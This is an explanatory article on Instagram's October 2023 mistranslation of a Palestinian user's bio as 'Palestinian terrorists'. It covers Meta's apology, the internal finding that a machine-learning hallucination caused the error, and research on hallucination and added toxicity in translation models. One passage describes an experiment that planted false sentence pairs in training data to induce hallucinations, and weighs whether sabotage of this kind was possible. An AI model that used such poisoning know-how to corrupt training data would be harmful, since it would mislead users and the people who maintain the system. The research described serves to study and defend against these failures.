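# Instagram's October 2023 mistranslation of Palestinian users' bios as "Palestinian terrorists"

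## What Instagram showed and how Meta responded

In October 2023, Instagram's translation software mistranslated a harmless user bio as a statement about "Palestinian terrorists". The bio consisted of the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji and the common Arabic phrase "alhamdulillah", which means "praise be to God" or "thank God". The English translation read "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." Meta, which owns Instagram, fixed the fault and apologised, but did not publicly explain the cause.

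The mistranslation came to light about a week into the Gaza war, which Human Rights Watch dates from the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. People were already complaining that Instagram was suppressing posts about Palestinians.

An Instagram bio is the short text in which users describe themselves on their profiles. If a bio is in a foreign language, the app can offer a "See translation" button. Pressing it shows a machine translation, which is produced by software trained on large collections of text and is not checked by a human. Instagram announced the button in June 2016. According to the announcement, reproduced in iClarified's *Instagram is Adding a Translation Button* (2016), the translation depends on the language of the text and the viewer's language settings. Bios, captions and comments still appear first in their original language, as The Christian Science Monitor's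 *Instagram* (2016) noted at the time.

Instagram never altered anyone's bio. The word "terrorist" appeared only in the translation, which people saw only if they pressed the translation button. Headlines such as Gizmodo's *Instagram Apologizes for Putting ‘Terrorist’ In Palestinian Users’ Bios* and Scripps News' *Meta apologizes after auto-translation adds 'terrorist' to profiles* suggest that Instagram had added the word to the profiles themselves. A reader who knew no Arabic could not tell that the Arabic phrase did not mention terrorists or fighting, and might well assume the owner had written what the English said. The owner had little reason to translate their own profile, and could have gone some time without knowing what others were reading.

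### What the button displayed

Nearly all the evidence for the exact wording comes from the screen recordings of one man, who posts on TikTok as ytkingkhan, or Khan Man, and on Instagram as khanman1996. The technology news site 404 Media, which broke the story, reported what his bio contained and how Instagram translated it. Ettinger's Daily Dot article, *‘Meta definitely needs to address this’*, followed his videos until the translation was correct.

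| Text in the bio | Stage | Translation displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian [flag] ٱلْحَمْدُ لِلَّٰهِ | First test | "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom" |
| The same text | After he had posted about the fault on Instagram | "Palestinian terrorists [flag] Praise be to Allah" |
| The same text | After the full fix | "Palestinian … thank God" |
| ٱلْحَمْدُ لِلَّٰهِ alone | Separate test for comparison | "Thank God" |

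The bio was easy to translate, since English readers could already understand the word "Palestinian" and the flag. A human translator would have written something like "Palestinian, thank God". In the first output, six of the eleven words ("terrorists are fighting for their freedom") correspond to nothing in the bio. That output also omits the flag and moves the Arabic phrase from the end to the front. It is strange even as a slur, because it describes the supposed terrorists as fighting for freedom. The later output keeps the flag and the original order, and adds only the word "terrorists".

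ytkingkhan noticed the oddity himself. In his first video he remarked that the Arabic phrase was the only part that was not in English, and that the software had translated that part correctly. The trouble was with the part that needed no translation: "they just inserted the t word in there".

Some later accounts report the translations differently. Arab News' *Instagram issue apology for labeling some Palestinian user-profiles as ‘terrorist’* (2023) gives the first output correctly in its summary, but the body of the article replaces "Palestinian terrorists" with "Palestinian individuals". That article and Shahid's *Instagram apologises for putting ‘terrorist’ on Palestinian profiles* (2023), a report for the Pakistani site Digital Rights Monitor, both give the corrected translation as just "Thank God". If they were right, the translation would have omitted the word "Palestinian". Ettinger,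 who describes the follow-up video directly, includes the word, and his version is probably more accurate.

### From the first sighting to the second article

ytkingkhan, who is not Palestinian, did not discover the fault. A Palestinian friend did, and told him about it. The friend wanted to stay anonymous, and Al-Sibai, in *Instagram Apologizes for Bug that Added “Terrorist” to Palestinian User Bios*, an article for Futurism, explains that he feared people would dox her, meaning publish her personal details. So he put the same text in his own bio and recorded what happened when he pressed the button.

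He posted the recordings on Sunday 15 October. Ettinger dates the first video to Monday, which a difference in time zones may explain. After he posted about the fault on Instagram, the long sentence changed to the shorter one that still contained "terrorists". He thought this was a failed attempt at a fix, which is plausible, but Meta's public statement does not confirm that anyone there had intervened by then. In a second video later the same day, he said the full correction came "almost immediately" after he posted the first.

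In that second video, Al-Sibai also said that the fault had been live for at least three hours. He said he worked this out from the timestamps on his Instagram Story, a type of post that disappears after 24 hours. The two statements are consistent if the three hours include the time before he went to TikTok. The fault may have lasted longer, since his friend had seen the mistranslation before he did and nobody has established when it first appeared.

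News coverage began after Meta had fixed the error, so reporters could not test it themselves. 404 Media published its report on Thursday 19 October, and the Guardian and the BBC followed on 20 October. Scripps News, citing a Meta spokesperson, reported that the fix was made earlier that week. Ettinger writes that the Daily Dot could not reproduce the error and had seen no other accounts of it, and that Meta did not respond when asked whether the claim was genuine. A sceptic who had only the recordings could reasonably have suspected a fake. ytkingkhan seems to have expected this, because he said he was showing the change as he had seen it happen so that viewers would know he had not made it up. Meta's apology to other outlets confirmed that the error was real.

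404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*, published six days after the first report, criticized Meta for still not explaining what had happened. In February 2024, The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* listed the mistranslation among the accusations made against Instagram since the start of the war, and noted that Meta had yet to explain the exact mechanism behind any particular mistake.

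### Meta's apology

When 404 Media sent Meta evidence of the mistranslation, a spokesperson immediately replied that the company had "fixed a problem that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" in some of its products, and added, "We sincerely apologize that this happened." Meta gave Gizmodo the same two sentences. Shahid reports that Meta had also apologised to the BBC and Guardian Australia by 20 October.

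Those two sentences confirm that the fault was real and that Meta considered it fixed, but they don't give the cause. Shahid and Arab News both wrote that Meta had attributed the error to a "bug", but the statement they quote mentions only "a problem", which could equally mean a software defect, bad training data (the texts from which a translation model learns) or a deliberate act by an employee. An internal finding on the cause later leaked, but Meta never gave a public explanation based on it.

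In its statement, Meta said only that the problem occurred "briefly". It gave no start or end time, so its account can't be compared with the three hours ytkingkhan reported. Meta also told Gizmodo that it had patched the problem quickly and that user accounts were no longer affected.

Meta's phrase "some of our products" is broader than the evidence from users, since ytkingkhan's recordings concern only Instagram bios. If Meta meant the plural literally, the same fault also appeared in another product, perhaps Facebook, but none of the press reports documents it there. The phrase could equally be stock press-office wording. "Inappropriate Arabic translations" is also imprecise, because the offending words were in English. Meta mentioned neither Palestinians nor the word "terrorist" in the statement.

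Meta also did not say how many people were affected, and nobody outside the company has been able to supply a figure. The public evidence probably supports no more than Al-Sibai's "at least two users", who are ytkingkhan and the friend whose bio he chose not to show. Shahid writes of "several Palestinian users" but identifies no other case.

The real number could still be much higher. Al-Sibai describes the bio's combination of words as common, and if the software always translated the same text the same way, every bio with that text could have been mistranslated while the fault lasted. We also don't know how many people pressed the button and read the result, which is probably more important for judging the harm.

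### First reactions

ytkingkhan did not ask for much. He hoped that his video would reach Meta and that the company would "offer some sort of explanation", although he could not imagine what would explain it. Nor did he want to let the matter drop once the translation worked again. To him it was "just insane" that the text had been up at all.

The best-known public response came from Fahad Ali of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights organisation. Ali, who is Palestinian, told the Guardian he hoped Meta would make clearer whether the cause lay in the level of automation, the training set or "the human factor in these tools". Martin echoed his call in *Instagram Egregiously Mistranslates Palestinian User Bios, Inserting Word “Terrorist”*, an article for the language-industry publication MultiLingual, and noted that Meta had shared no details of how the mistranslation occurred.

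Ali also raised concerns about moderation. He said Meta often blames automated moderation for its errors, but it seemed increasingly to be Palestinian voices "getting caught up in this". Moderation means deciding which posts and accounts to remove, hide or restrict, and "See translation" does none of those things. Someone in Ali's position might understandably raise both issues together, because the same company was responsible for both and they affected the same people. Still, whether Meta moderated Palestinians fairly and where the word "terrorists" came from are separate questions that need separate evidence.

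The timing made it harder for people to separate the mistranslation from claims of deliberate suppression. On Wednesday 18 October, Meta published a blog post that denied deliberately suppressing anyone's voice and blamed a bug for a drop in the reach of some Stories. The next day, 404 Media reported the mistranslation, a second apparent malfunction that had inserted a slur into translations of Palestinian users' bios.

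A former Facebook employee told the Guardian that people inside the company were also losing patience with such explanations. The person spoke anonymously, was still in touch with staff and had access to internal discussions. According to Al-Sibai, the former employee said the episode had "really pushed a lot of people over the edge" and that Meta could not "keep blaming it on glitches" while it was feeding the idea that all Palestinians are terrorists. This is one unnamed source describing other people's mood, and the remark also covered alleged account suspensions and shadow bans (users' term for a platform quietly reducing the reach of an account or post). Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, offers some support. It describes anger among Muslim employees in the same period, though over the moderation of Palestinians'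 content.

Meta's silence about the cause also left room for speculation. 404 Media's second article mentions two theories circulating at the time, a disgruntled employee and state interference, without endorsing either. Aliya Bhatia, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told 404 Media that companies could at least disclose which types of models they use, which languages they train them on and where the training data comes from. Those disclosures would not have explained this error, but they would have given outside researchers a starting point for investigating it.

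US Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the case in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 14 December 2023. She described the bio and quoted both mistranslations. She wrote that more than 90 human rights and civil society organisations had raised the alarm about reports that Meta was suppressing, filtering and mistranslating content related to Palestine. Most of her letter was about the suppression.

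## What the evidence shows about the cause

Meta's apology did not identify the cause, but within days the press had obtained an internal finding that the translation software was at fault. That finding, the user recordings and the research on how such software fails are all consistent with an accidental error by a language model. It is much less clear why the error produced the word "terrorists".

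### What the user test can settle

When ytkingkhan tested the Arabic phrase "alhamdulillah" alone, the translation no longer included the word "terrorists". The error therefore depended on something else in the bio, not on a fixed mistranslation of the phrase.

But he removed the word and the flag together, so it is unclear whether the word, the flag or the combination triggered the slur. 404 Media's second article said that adding "Palestinian" triggered it, which is plausible but goes further than his test showed. He would have had to try the phrase with only the word and then with only the flag to separate their effects. Swapping in "Jordanian" or "Israeli" with the matching flag would have been even more useful, because a fault that affected every nationality would need a different explanation from one that affected only Palestinians. No such comparisons seem to exist from before the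 fix, and outsiders can't run them now.

In the recordings, the English for the Arabic phrase varied between tests, from "Praise be to god" to "Thank God". The rest of the bio may have affected even this correctly translated part, as one would expect if the software translated the text as a whole instead of looking up each piece. Meta may also have changed the software between recordings. Both ytkingkhan and his friend got the error, so it probably wasn't a single random slip.

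### Meta's internal finding

On 21 October 2023, two days after the story broke, the Wall Street Journal published *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments*, an article mostly about how Meta was filtering comments during the war. The Journal had seen an internal document on the mistranslation. It reported that Meta had declared a "site event", an urgent problem that needs immediate repair, and that an investigation had found that hallucinations by a machine learning system caused the error.

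This is the best evidence available on the cause, because Meta's investigators could examine the system and were not writing for the public. But the public has only the Journal's brief account of their conclusion, which does not name the model or explain how the investigators reached it.

The fault may also have been wider than the recordings show. The Journal reported that Meta's systems mistranslated certain harmless Arabic references to Palestinians, with "Palestinian terrorists" as one result among others. ytkingkhan's bio, however, referred to Palestinians only in English. Either the Journal's description is slightly imprecise, or the fault also affected texts that named Palestinians in Arabic. If it did, the error did not depend on the mix of languages in his bio.

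In machine translation, a hallucination is fluent output whose content has no basis in the source text. The term fits what users saw, but it doesn't explain why the output contained "Palestinian terrorists" rather than, for example, "Palestinian students".

### Nicholas and Bhatia's explanation

Bhatia and Gabriel Nicholas, her colleague at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested a possible source of the word. Four months before the incident, *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) examined the use of large language models to analyse content in languages other than English. They warned that automated systems such as chatbots and content moderation work far better in English than in other languages.

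Translation models learn from text scraped from the internet, much of it in English, and that text includes years of posts calling Palestinians terrorists. A model trained on it could learn to associate "Palestinian" with "terrorist" and add the second word to translations where it doesn't belong. Nicholas told 404 Media that the association had to be somewhere in the training data, because the model was "not going to pull that association out of thin air".

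They made clear that they were inferring this from outside the company, and stressed that Meta's opacity made it impossible to be certain what had happened. Nicholas also left open whether the error was a one-off or a sign of systematic bias, and whether any such bias lay in the English data, the Arabic data or somewhere else.

It is not even known which model translated the bios. Meta had released NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, in 2022, and SeamlessM4T, which translates both speech and text, in August 2023. Instagram may have used either model or neither. Meta would not tell 404 Media whether SeamlessM4T was behind the translated bios.

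Al Sharou (2025), in *When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation*, also considers biased training data a plausible cause. She argues partly that the media have linked Islamic expressions such as "alhamdulillah" with violence. The user test counts against this, since Instagram translated "alhamdulillah" acceptably every time. Her other suggestion, that the data reflected the habit of describing Palestinians collectively as terrorists, fits the recordings better.

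### How a translation model picks its words

To see how an association in the training data could end up in a translation of an innocent text, it helps to look at how these models work. A typical model builds a translation one word at a time, and the probability it gives to a whole translation is

p(y|x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here x is the source text, y is the translation, y_t is the word at position t, and y_<t is all the words before it. The symbol ∏ means that the model multiplies the probabilities of the individual words. In practice the units are tokens, which can be parts of words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every item in its vocabulary. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the translation and repeats the calculation until it picks a marker that ends the text. Many systems build several candidate translations at once and choose the most probable.

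The translation model produces each new word based on both the source text and the translation so far. The source supplies the meaning, and the words already produced help keep the English fluent. When the source has too little influence, the model continues the English text with wording that was common in its training data.

ytkingkhan's bio may well have been a weak source in this sense. It was very short, had no verb, and combined two languages with an emoji, which makes it unlike most of the sentence pairs that translation models learn from. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on NLLB-200, lists unfamiliar tokens, rare words and unusual constructions as potential triggers for offensive additions. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that translation errors are a particular problem for dialect and mixed-language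 text.

A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the translation so far ends in "Palestinian" and the model must produce the next word. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns are weighted averages of two influences, the source text and common English word patterns. Averaging makes the effect easier to see, though a real model doesn't separate the two influences.

| What comes next | Source alone | English habit alone | Source has weight 0.8 | Source has weight 0.1 |
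|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation or the end of the text | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.740 | 0.180 |
| "people" | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.139 |
| "terrorists" | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.226 |
| All other words together | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.140 | 0.455 |

With a weight of 0.8 on the source, the probability of "terrorists" is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058, and the correct choice is much more likely. With a weight of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.226, and "terrorists" becomes the most likely single word, assuming the other words' combined probability of 0.455 is spread across many of them. "Terrorists" overtakes the correct choice when the weight on the source drops below about 0.14.

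A model's learned tendencies in English are the same whether the source text guides the translation strongly or weakly. A model could therefore associate Palestinians with terrorism for years and still translate most mentions of them correctly, because the association only affects the translation when that guidance is weak. Once "terrorists" is part of the translation, it affects every later word. "Are fighting for their freedom" fluently continues the sentence, even though the bio contained nothing like it.

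### Experiments on hallucination

Researchers had produced failures of this general kind by 2018, when Katherine Lee and colleagues reported that a small change to a source text could make a model produce a completely different translation. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt looked for the causes in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), using small models trained on up to 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences.

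The researchers first identified sentences that the models had memorised, meaning those they translated much better if the exact sentences had been in the training data. They took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others at random, and inserted one common word at the start of each, trying 30 different words. This produced at least one hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences, but for only one of the random sentences. The gap depends on how memorisation is measured, and with the crudest measure it was only eight against four. The experiment still shows that a small addition can turn a good translation into nonsense. ytkingkhan's test shows the same pattern, but the parallel is loose because his additions had a meaning of their own.

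Their other experiment is more relevant to where the invented words come from. They paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German sentences and added these false pairs to the training data. The model hallucinated on nine of 21 test sentences, and eight of those outputs exactly copied English sentences from the training data. For example, it translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". A model trained without the false pairs hallucinated on none of the 21. Yet the two models scored almost the same on an ordinary test set (33.3 and 33.7 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations), so a developer who looked only at average quality could easily have missed the problem.

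*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect without anyone planting false pairs. The researchers studied M2M-100, a family of models that translate between 100 languages. Some of the models' hallucinations contained toxic text, and the same toxic phrases appeared for several unrelated source sentences. When the researchers searched the web data behind the training set, they found translations that matched the toxic output word for word. This is the best direct support for Nicholas's claim that such words have to come from somewhere.

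The same study also gives reasons for caution. The toxic hallucinations appeared mainly in translations out of English, and almost exclusively in languages with little training data, whereas Instagram's error was in a translation into English. When M2M-100 hallucinated while translating into English from languages with moderate or plentiful data, it nearly always produced repetitive babble, but Instagram displayed a fluent sentence. If Instagram used a model of this type, the error was unusual. However, the researchers tested the models mostly on well-formed sentences, and a bio with a flag in it is a different kind of input.

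Researchers have not fully settled how translation models come to neglect the source text. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that hallucinations often accompanied a poor internal representation of the source and fragile links between source and output. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) points out that earlier evidence that models rely too much on the words they have already produced came from artificial cases, in which researchers made the model start its output with random words.

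### Toxicity added by translation

Meta's researchers had also studied the more specific problem of translations that add offensive content. For *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a version of NLLB-200 to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences described people by traits such as age, ethnicity, religion or disability ("I am a disabled parent"). The researchers then searched the translations for words on lists of profanities, insults and hate speech. The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and was below 1% in all but 13 of them. The rate was highest, at 3.0%, for descriptions that used made-up words, which is consistent with the idea that unusual input makes added toxicity more likely.

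The study also estimated how much each translated word depended on the source. Toxic words depended on it slightly less than average (37.5% against 39.0%). Dependence under 40% was treated as a likely sign of hallucination, and a little over half of the toxic words aligned with the descriptions fell below that line. The rest were more likely ordinary mistranslations, such as a Catalan insult for the English word "gangly". Words that depended little on the source and also changed unpredictably from sentence to sentence were toxic twice as often as usual, but still only 0.6% of the time.

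Later tests found similar overall rates. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) tested translation into and out of English and found added toxicity in up to 1.7% of translations with one detector and up to 2.3% with another. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covered 207 languages, an automatic detector flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations from each system tested, including a version of NLLB-200.

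These low figures are limited evidence about Instagram. Costa-jussà and colleagues translated only out of English, and they noted that their sentences, written as parts of a conversation, could not measure toxicity in biographical text, which includes bios. A test based on a list of slurs and profanities could also pass "Palestinian terrorists" as harmless, because "terrorist" is a normal word in the news and is probably missing from such a list. The phrase is offensive because the software applied it to someone who had merely said they were Palestinian.

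### Translation by large language models

More recent research describes errors that look a lot like the lone "terrorists" in Instagram's second output. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026), written by two employees of the translation company Language Weaver, examines what large language models add when they translate. Older translation models often produced obvious babble, but large language models can insert a word or two that fit the context perfectly. In one example, the English source said "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation added that the programme was North Korea's.

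Vasileva and Sim found 22 additions among 197 English-to-Italian translations, but they had collected these translations to study such errors, so the figure is not a general error rate. The additions were hard to detect. Measures of similarity in meaning could miss them because a translation with one extra word still resembles its source. Another method checked for words in the translation that correspond to nothing in the source. To avoid too many false alarms, it flagged only runs of at least two or three such words, so it would have missed "terrorists" if that were the only word added.

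The North Korea example also shows how an association can look like knowledge. The model filled in the country that the phrase usually refers to, and the guess may have been right. The same process could have produced "Palestinian terrorists" from a prejudiced association rather than a factual one. But one short output is too little evidence to conclude that Instagram used a large language model in 2023.

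### Weighing the explanations

A learned association between "Palestinian" and "terrorist" fits the evidence best. It explains why the Arabic phrase alone didn't trigger the error, why the invented word came right after "Palestinian", and why Meta's investigators called the error a hallucination. The association more likely came from the English side of the training data, since the software added an English word after another English word. But nobody outside Meta has been able to search the training data for this pairing, as Guerreiro and colleagues could with M2M-100's.

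A learned association also doesn't explain the timing. People had been calling Palestinians terrorists online for years, but Meta described the problem as brief. If that is accurate, something changed shortly before the problem began, perhaps the version of the model. Otherwise, the fault could have been there for longer without anyone reporting it.

A shortage of data on Arabic dialects is a weaker explanation. Bhatia raised it with 404 Media, and the Journal reported that Meta's moderation tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. Scarce data can cause hallucinations. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), five large language models translated between Bangla and Sylheti, which has far less training data. Human judges typically found invented or inconsistent content in 15% to 17% of the translations, but in about 13% when the prompt included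 guidance on the dialect.

But the only Arabic in ytkingkhan's bio was a stock phrase that the software translated correctly. Standard Arabic isn't short of data, either. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic-related texts, scoring their overlap with human translations out of 100 and requiring at least 45. In 2023, Microsoft's system scored 68 and Google's 70 from Arabic into English. This objection doesn't refute Bhatia's broader point. If the texts that mention Palestinians are mostly about violence, a model has few examples of Palestinians simply describing themselves. But that is a version of the learned-association explanation and has little to do with dialect.

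The remaining theories are that a disgruntled employee or a state hard-coded the insult. The mention of fighting for freedom counts against both, since it weakens the insult. A hard-coded insult would also be more likely to disappear when Meta removed it than to turn into a shorter one. According to the Journal, the internal investigation attributed the error to the machine learning system, not a person.

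None of this strictly rules out sabotage. Raunak and colleagues deliberately planted false pairs in their training data, and the resulting errors still counted as hallucinations. An employee who did the same at Meta could have produced an error that looked accidental from outside. But the false pairs made up about 12% of a small training set, and it would be much harder to add that proportion to the billions of sentences used to train a large commercial model. No one has produced evidence that an employee or a state tried.

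## How the case compares with other errors in Meta's products

Meta's translation software has caused problems both before and since October 2023. Al Sharou compared the bio error with three earlier mistranslations on Facebook, examining the errors and how Meta treated the people affected. She chose cases that major news outlets had covered, that had harmed a community, and that had prompted a public reaction from Meta, such as a correction or an apology.

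Cases chosen this way can't show how often such errors occur, and Al Sharou accepts that serious ones may be rare. The criteria also exclude every error that Meta ignored, which makes it hard to compare Meta's responses. A reader's comment under *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes what may be an ignored error. According to the comment, Facebook translated a standard Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" from Hanukkah until at least Passover, and users found no effective way to complain.

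### The three earlier cases

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photo from a building site with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police believed the translation and arrested him (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). The photo showed a man leaning against a bulldozer, which added to the suspicion, according to Gizmodo, because attackers had used bulldozers before. Apparently no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police released him after several hours of questioning.

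Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager at Facebook, apologised to the man and his family but said only that the system had "misinterpreted what this individual posted". The caption was a single colloquial word, يصبحهم, roughly "may He give them a good morning". Readers of Language Log guessed that the software had confused it with either يصبهم, which has one letter fewer and can mean "hurt them", or يذبحهم, which differs by one letter and means "slaughter them". If either guess is right, the software misread a word in the caption. Nothing in the 2023 bio resembled "terrorists", so the two errors probably arose differently, although both made a harmless Palestinian text sound violent. Al Sharou suspects biased training data in both cases. Bias could still have contributed to the 2017 error by making the violent reading more probable than the friendly one.

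The second case concerned China's president, Xi Jinping, who visited Myanmar in January 2020. Facebook translated his name from Burmese as "Mr. Shithole" throughout a statement on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, Myanmar's state counsellor. *Facebook apologizes after vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name* (McPherson, 2020) quotes an early statement in which Facebook said it had fixed the fault and was still looking for the cause. *Facebook Says Technical Error Caused Vulgar Translation of Chinese Leader's Name* (The Wire, 2020) reports Facebook's later explanation that its Burmese database did not contain Xi's name, so the system had guessed. Similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi" produced the same insult. Afterwards, the option to translate Burmese posts into English seemed to stop working on Suu Kyi's and the government's pages.

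The third error appeared on 28 July 2020, when the broadcaster Thai PBS announced, in English, a candle-lighting ceremony for the Thai king's birthday. Al Sharou cites an account that Facebook's Thai version turned the birthday into a "Memorial Day", a term associated with mourning. The Thai press would not print the wording. Slator's *Thai Machine Translation Leads to Mistranslation of Social Media Facebook Post* (2020) reports that negative statements about the monarchy can bring up to 15 years in prison. Facebook offered a "profound apology" and temporarily switched off automatic translation on Facebook and Instagram. The Thaiger's *Facebook faux pas* (2020) reports that Facebook called the fault purely technical and denied that a hack or malicious act had caused it.

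### Whether leaders received better treatment

Al Sharou argues that Meta showed an ethical double standard by taking the errors about Xi and the Thai king more seriously than this one. It apologised for those errors, switched translation off and gave detailed explanations. It did less for Palestinians, who in her view suffered at least as badly.

The claim about explanations fits the Xi case well but the Thai case poorly. In Thailand the company ruled out sabotage, but calling the error "technical" was hardly more informative than the "problem" Meta admitted to in October 2023.

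Four cases are also a very small sample. If two of the four had received a fuller response by chance, the probability that those two would be the leaders' cases is one in six, because four cases form six possible pairs. The leaders' cases involved Burmese and Thai, and both Palestinian cases involved Arabic, so the effects of rank and language can't be separated in this sample.

In August 2018, Reuters reported that Facebook had translated a Burmese call to kill Rohingya Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook switched off Burmese translation on 28 August, and a spokeswoman said the article and user feedback had prompted the decision, according to The Fiji Times. Of the errors compared here, this one is the closest to a hallucination, since the rainbow has no obvious basis in the source. It also removed a call to violence from the text, whereas the Instagram error added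 the word "terrorists" to the translated bios.

In July 2024, Facebook translated "junjung kasih", a Malay expression of thanks to royalty, as "condolences" in a post about the installation of Malaysia's king. Malay Mail's *RTM says auto-translate system behind erroneous Facebook ‘condolence’ message for King’s installation* (2024) reported the next day that Meta had fixed the error. In Free Malaysia Today's *Meta apologises for error in Facebook’s ‘auto-translation’* (2024), a Meta director apologises at some length but gives the cause only as a "technical error".

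A year later, Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute in Kannada to an actress who had died. Instagram's English version began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". In *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*, Orie quotes Meta's reply, which was almost the same sentence it had used about the Palestinian bios: "We fixed an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation." The following day the translation still garbled who had died and who was paying respects. Siddaramaiah's office had asked Meta to suspend Kannada translation until it improved, and there is no report that Meta did.

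| Error | Leader involved | Cause Meta gave publicly | Translation switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good morning", 2017 | No | System misinterpreted the post | Not reported |
| Burmese hate speech, 2018 | No | None reported | Yes |
| Xi's name, 2020 | Yes | Name missing from Burmese data | Apparently, at least on some pages |
| Thai king's birthday, 2020 | Yes | "Technical", no hack | Yes |
| Palestinian bios, 2023 | No | None | Not reported |
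| Malaysian king, 2024 | Yes | "Technical error" | Not reported |
| Karnataka's chief minister, 2025 | Yes | None | Not reported |

Every switch-off in the table involved Burmese or Thai. The Thaiger's *Thai-English auto-translate down on Facebook due to “technical issues”* describes another, undated one, in which Facebook suspended Thai-to-English translation and would not say whether the government had complained. Language therefore predicts the switch-offs at least as well as rank does. A company might reasonably withdraw translation for a language it handles badly but hesitate to do so for Arabic, which far more people use. Thailand also had unusual leverage. VietnamPlus' *Thailand threatens legal action against Facebook over restriction requests* reports that the country's digital minister was threatening in the same weeks to take Facebook to court for leaving up content the government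 considered illegal.

The faults also differed in how hard they were to diagnose. Facebook could find a missing name by checking its data and confirm the cause by trying similar words. A hallucination that depends on a particular combination of words and symbols is harder to trace. That only partly excuses Meta, because it had an internal finding within days and could have published it. Al Sharou mentions that Google explained a fault in 2022, after Google Translate illustrated the Arabic word for "planning" with a sentence about blowing up a car. Google blamed biased training data and removed the example.

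Two recent moderation errors suggest that high-ranking users get an apology from someone more senior but no better explanation. After Facebook restricted a post by India's prime minister in July 2026, Meta's head of global affairs apologised to an Indian minister, but the company gave the cause only as an "operational error" (Reuters, *Meta apologises to India for restricting PM Modi's post*, 2026). That October, Instagram wrongly took the account of No Kings, a US protest movement, offline. Within a day, a Meta spokesman explained that an AI tool had been reading profiles and posts in sudden bursts, which the security systems mistook for bot traffic (Hutchinson, *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, 2026). Al Sharou is right that Meta's responses have been uneven, but the evidence that status explains the difference is weak.

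### The WhatsApp stickers

Two weeks after the bio error became news, the Guardian reported that a new AI sticker generator in WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, drew children with guns when users typed prompts such as "Palestinian". Similar prompts about Israelis produced neutral or positive images, according to the OECD's *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts*.

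Feteih (2023), in *When AI Systems Fail*, treats the stickers and the bio as two examples of the same failure. In both, software added violence to a neutral mention of Palestinians. The sticker generator ran on Llama 2, a language model, and Emu, an image model, so the same stereotype appeared in a product that does something quite different from translation. This makes a common source in online text and images more plausible but doesn't prove one. People also tried the Israeli equivalent in the sticker generator, a comparison that is missing for the bio.

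The sticker and translation errors differ in ways that matter for judging the harm. An image generator given only the word "Palestinian" has to invent most of what it draws, whereas a translator should add nothing to the original text. The person who requested a sticker saw the result and could decide not to send it, but the bio's owner didn't see the translation that strangers read as the owner's own words.

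Meta apologised for the translation, but a spokesperson responded to the stickers by saying that the company had warned at launch that its models "could return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". Feteih argues that Meta should withdraw such features until they work fairly, instead of leaving them available while it improves them.

### What Meta now discloses

Meta publishes a lot about its translation research. *Omnilingual MT*, from March 2026, describes models for more than 1,600 languages built on Llama 3, the kinds of text used to train them, and a new classifier for toxic language. But users can't learn from it which model translates their bios. Meta comes closer on its NLLB-200 page, where it says it uses "modelling techniques and learnings" from the project to improve translations on Facebook and Instagram, but that description could fit many different systems.

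Meta's disclosures about training data are broad. In a July 2026 summary for Muse Spark, a general-purpose model, Meta (2026) lists publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. Outsiders cannot tell from such a general list whether the data links Palestinians with terrorism. Meta does explain specific products in "system cards". It has released 22 on how AI shapes what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and presents them as a way to help users understand ranking and recommendations. A card for translation could name the model, the date of its last update and the tests it had passed.

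### Which remedies would have caught the error

Of the remedies researchers have proposed, testing had the best chance of catching the bio error before release. Nicholas suggested to 404 Media that Meta bring in Arabic-language researchers who could spot such problems sooner. Arabic speakers would know which phrases people put in their bios. But a tester who didn't know Arabic could probably have seen that something was wrong, because the added word was English.

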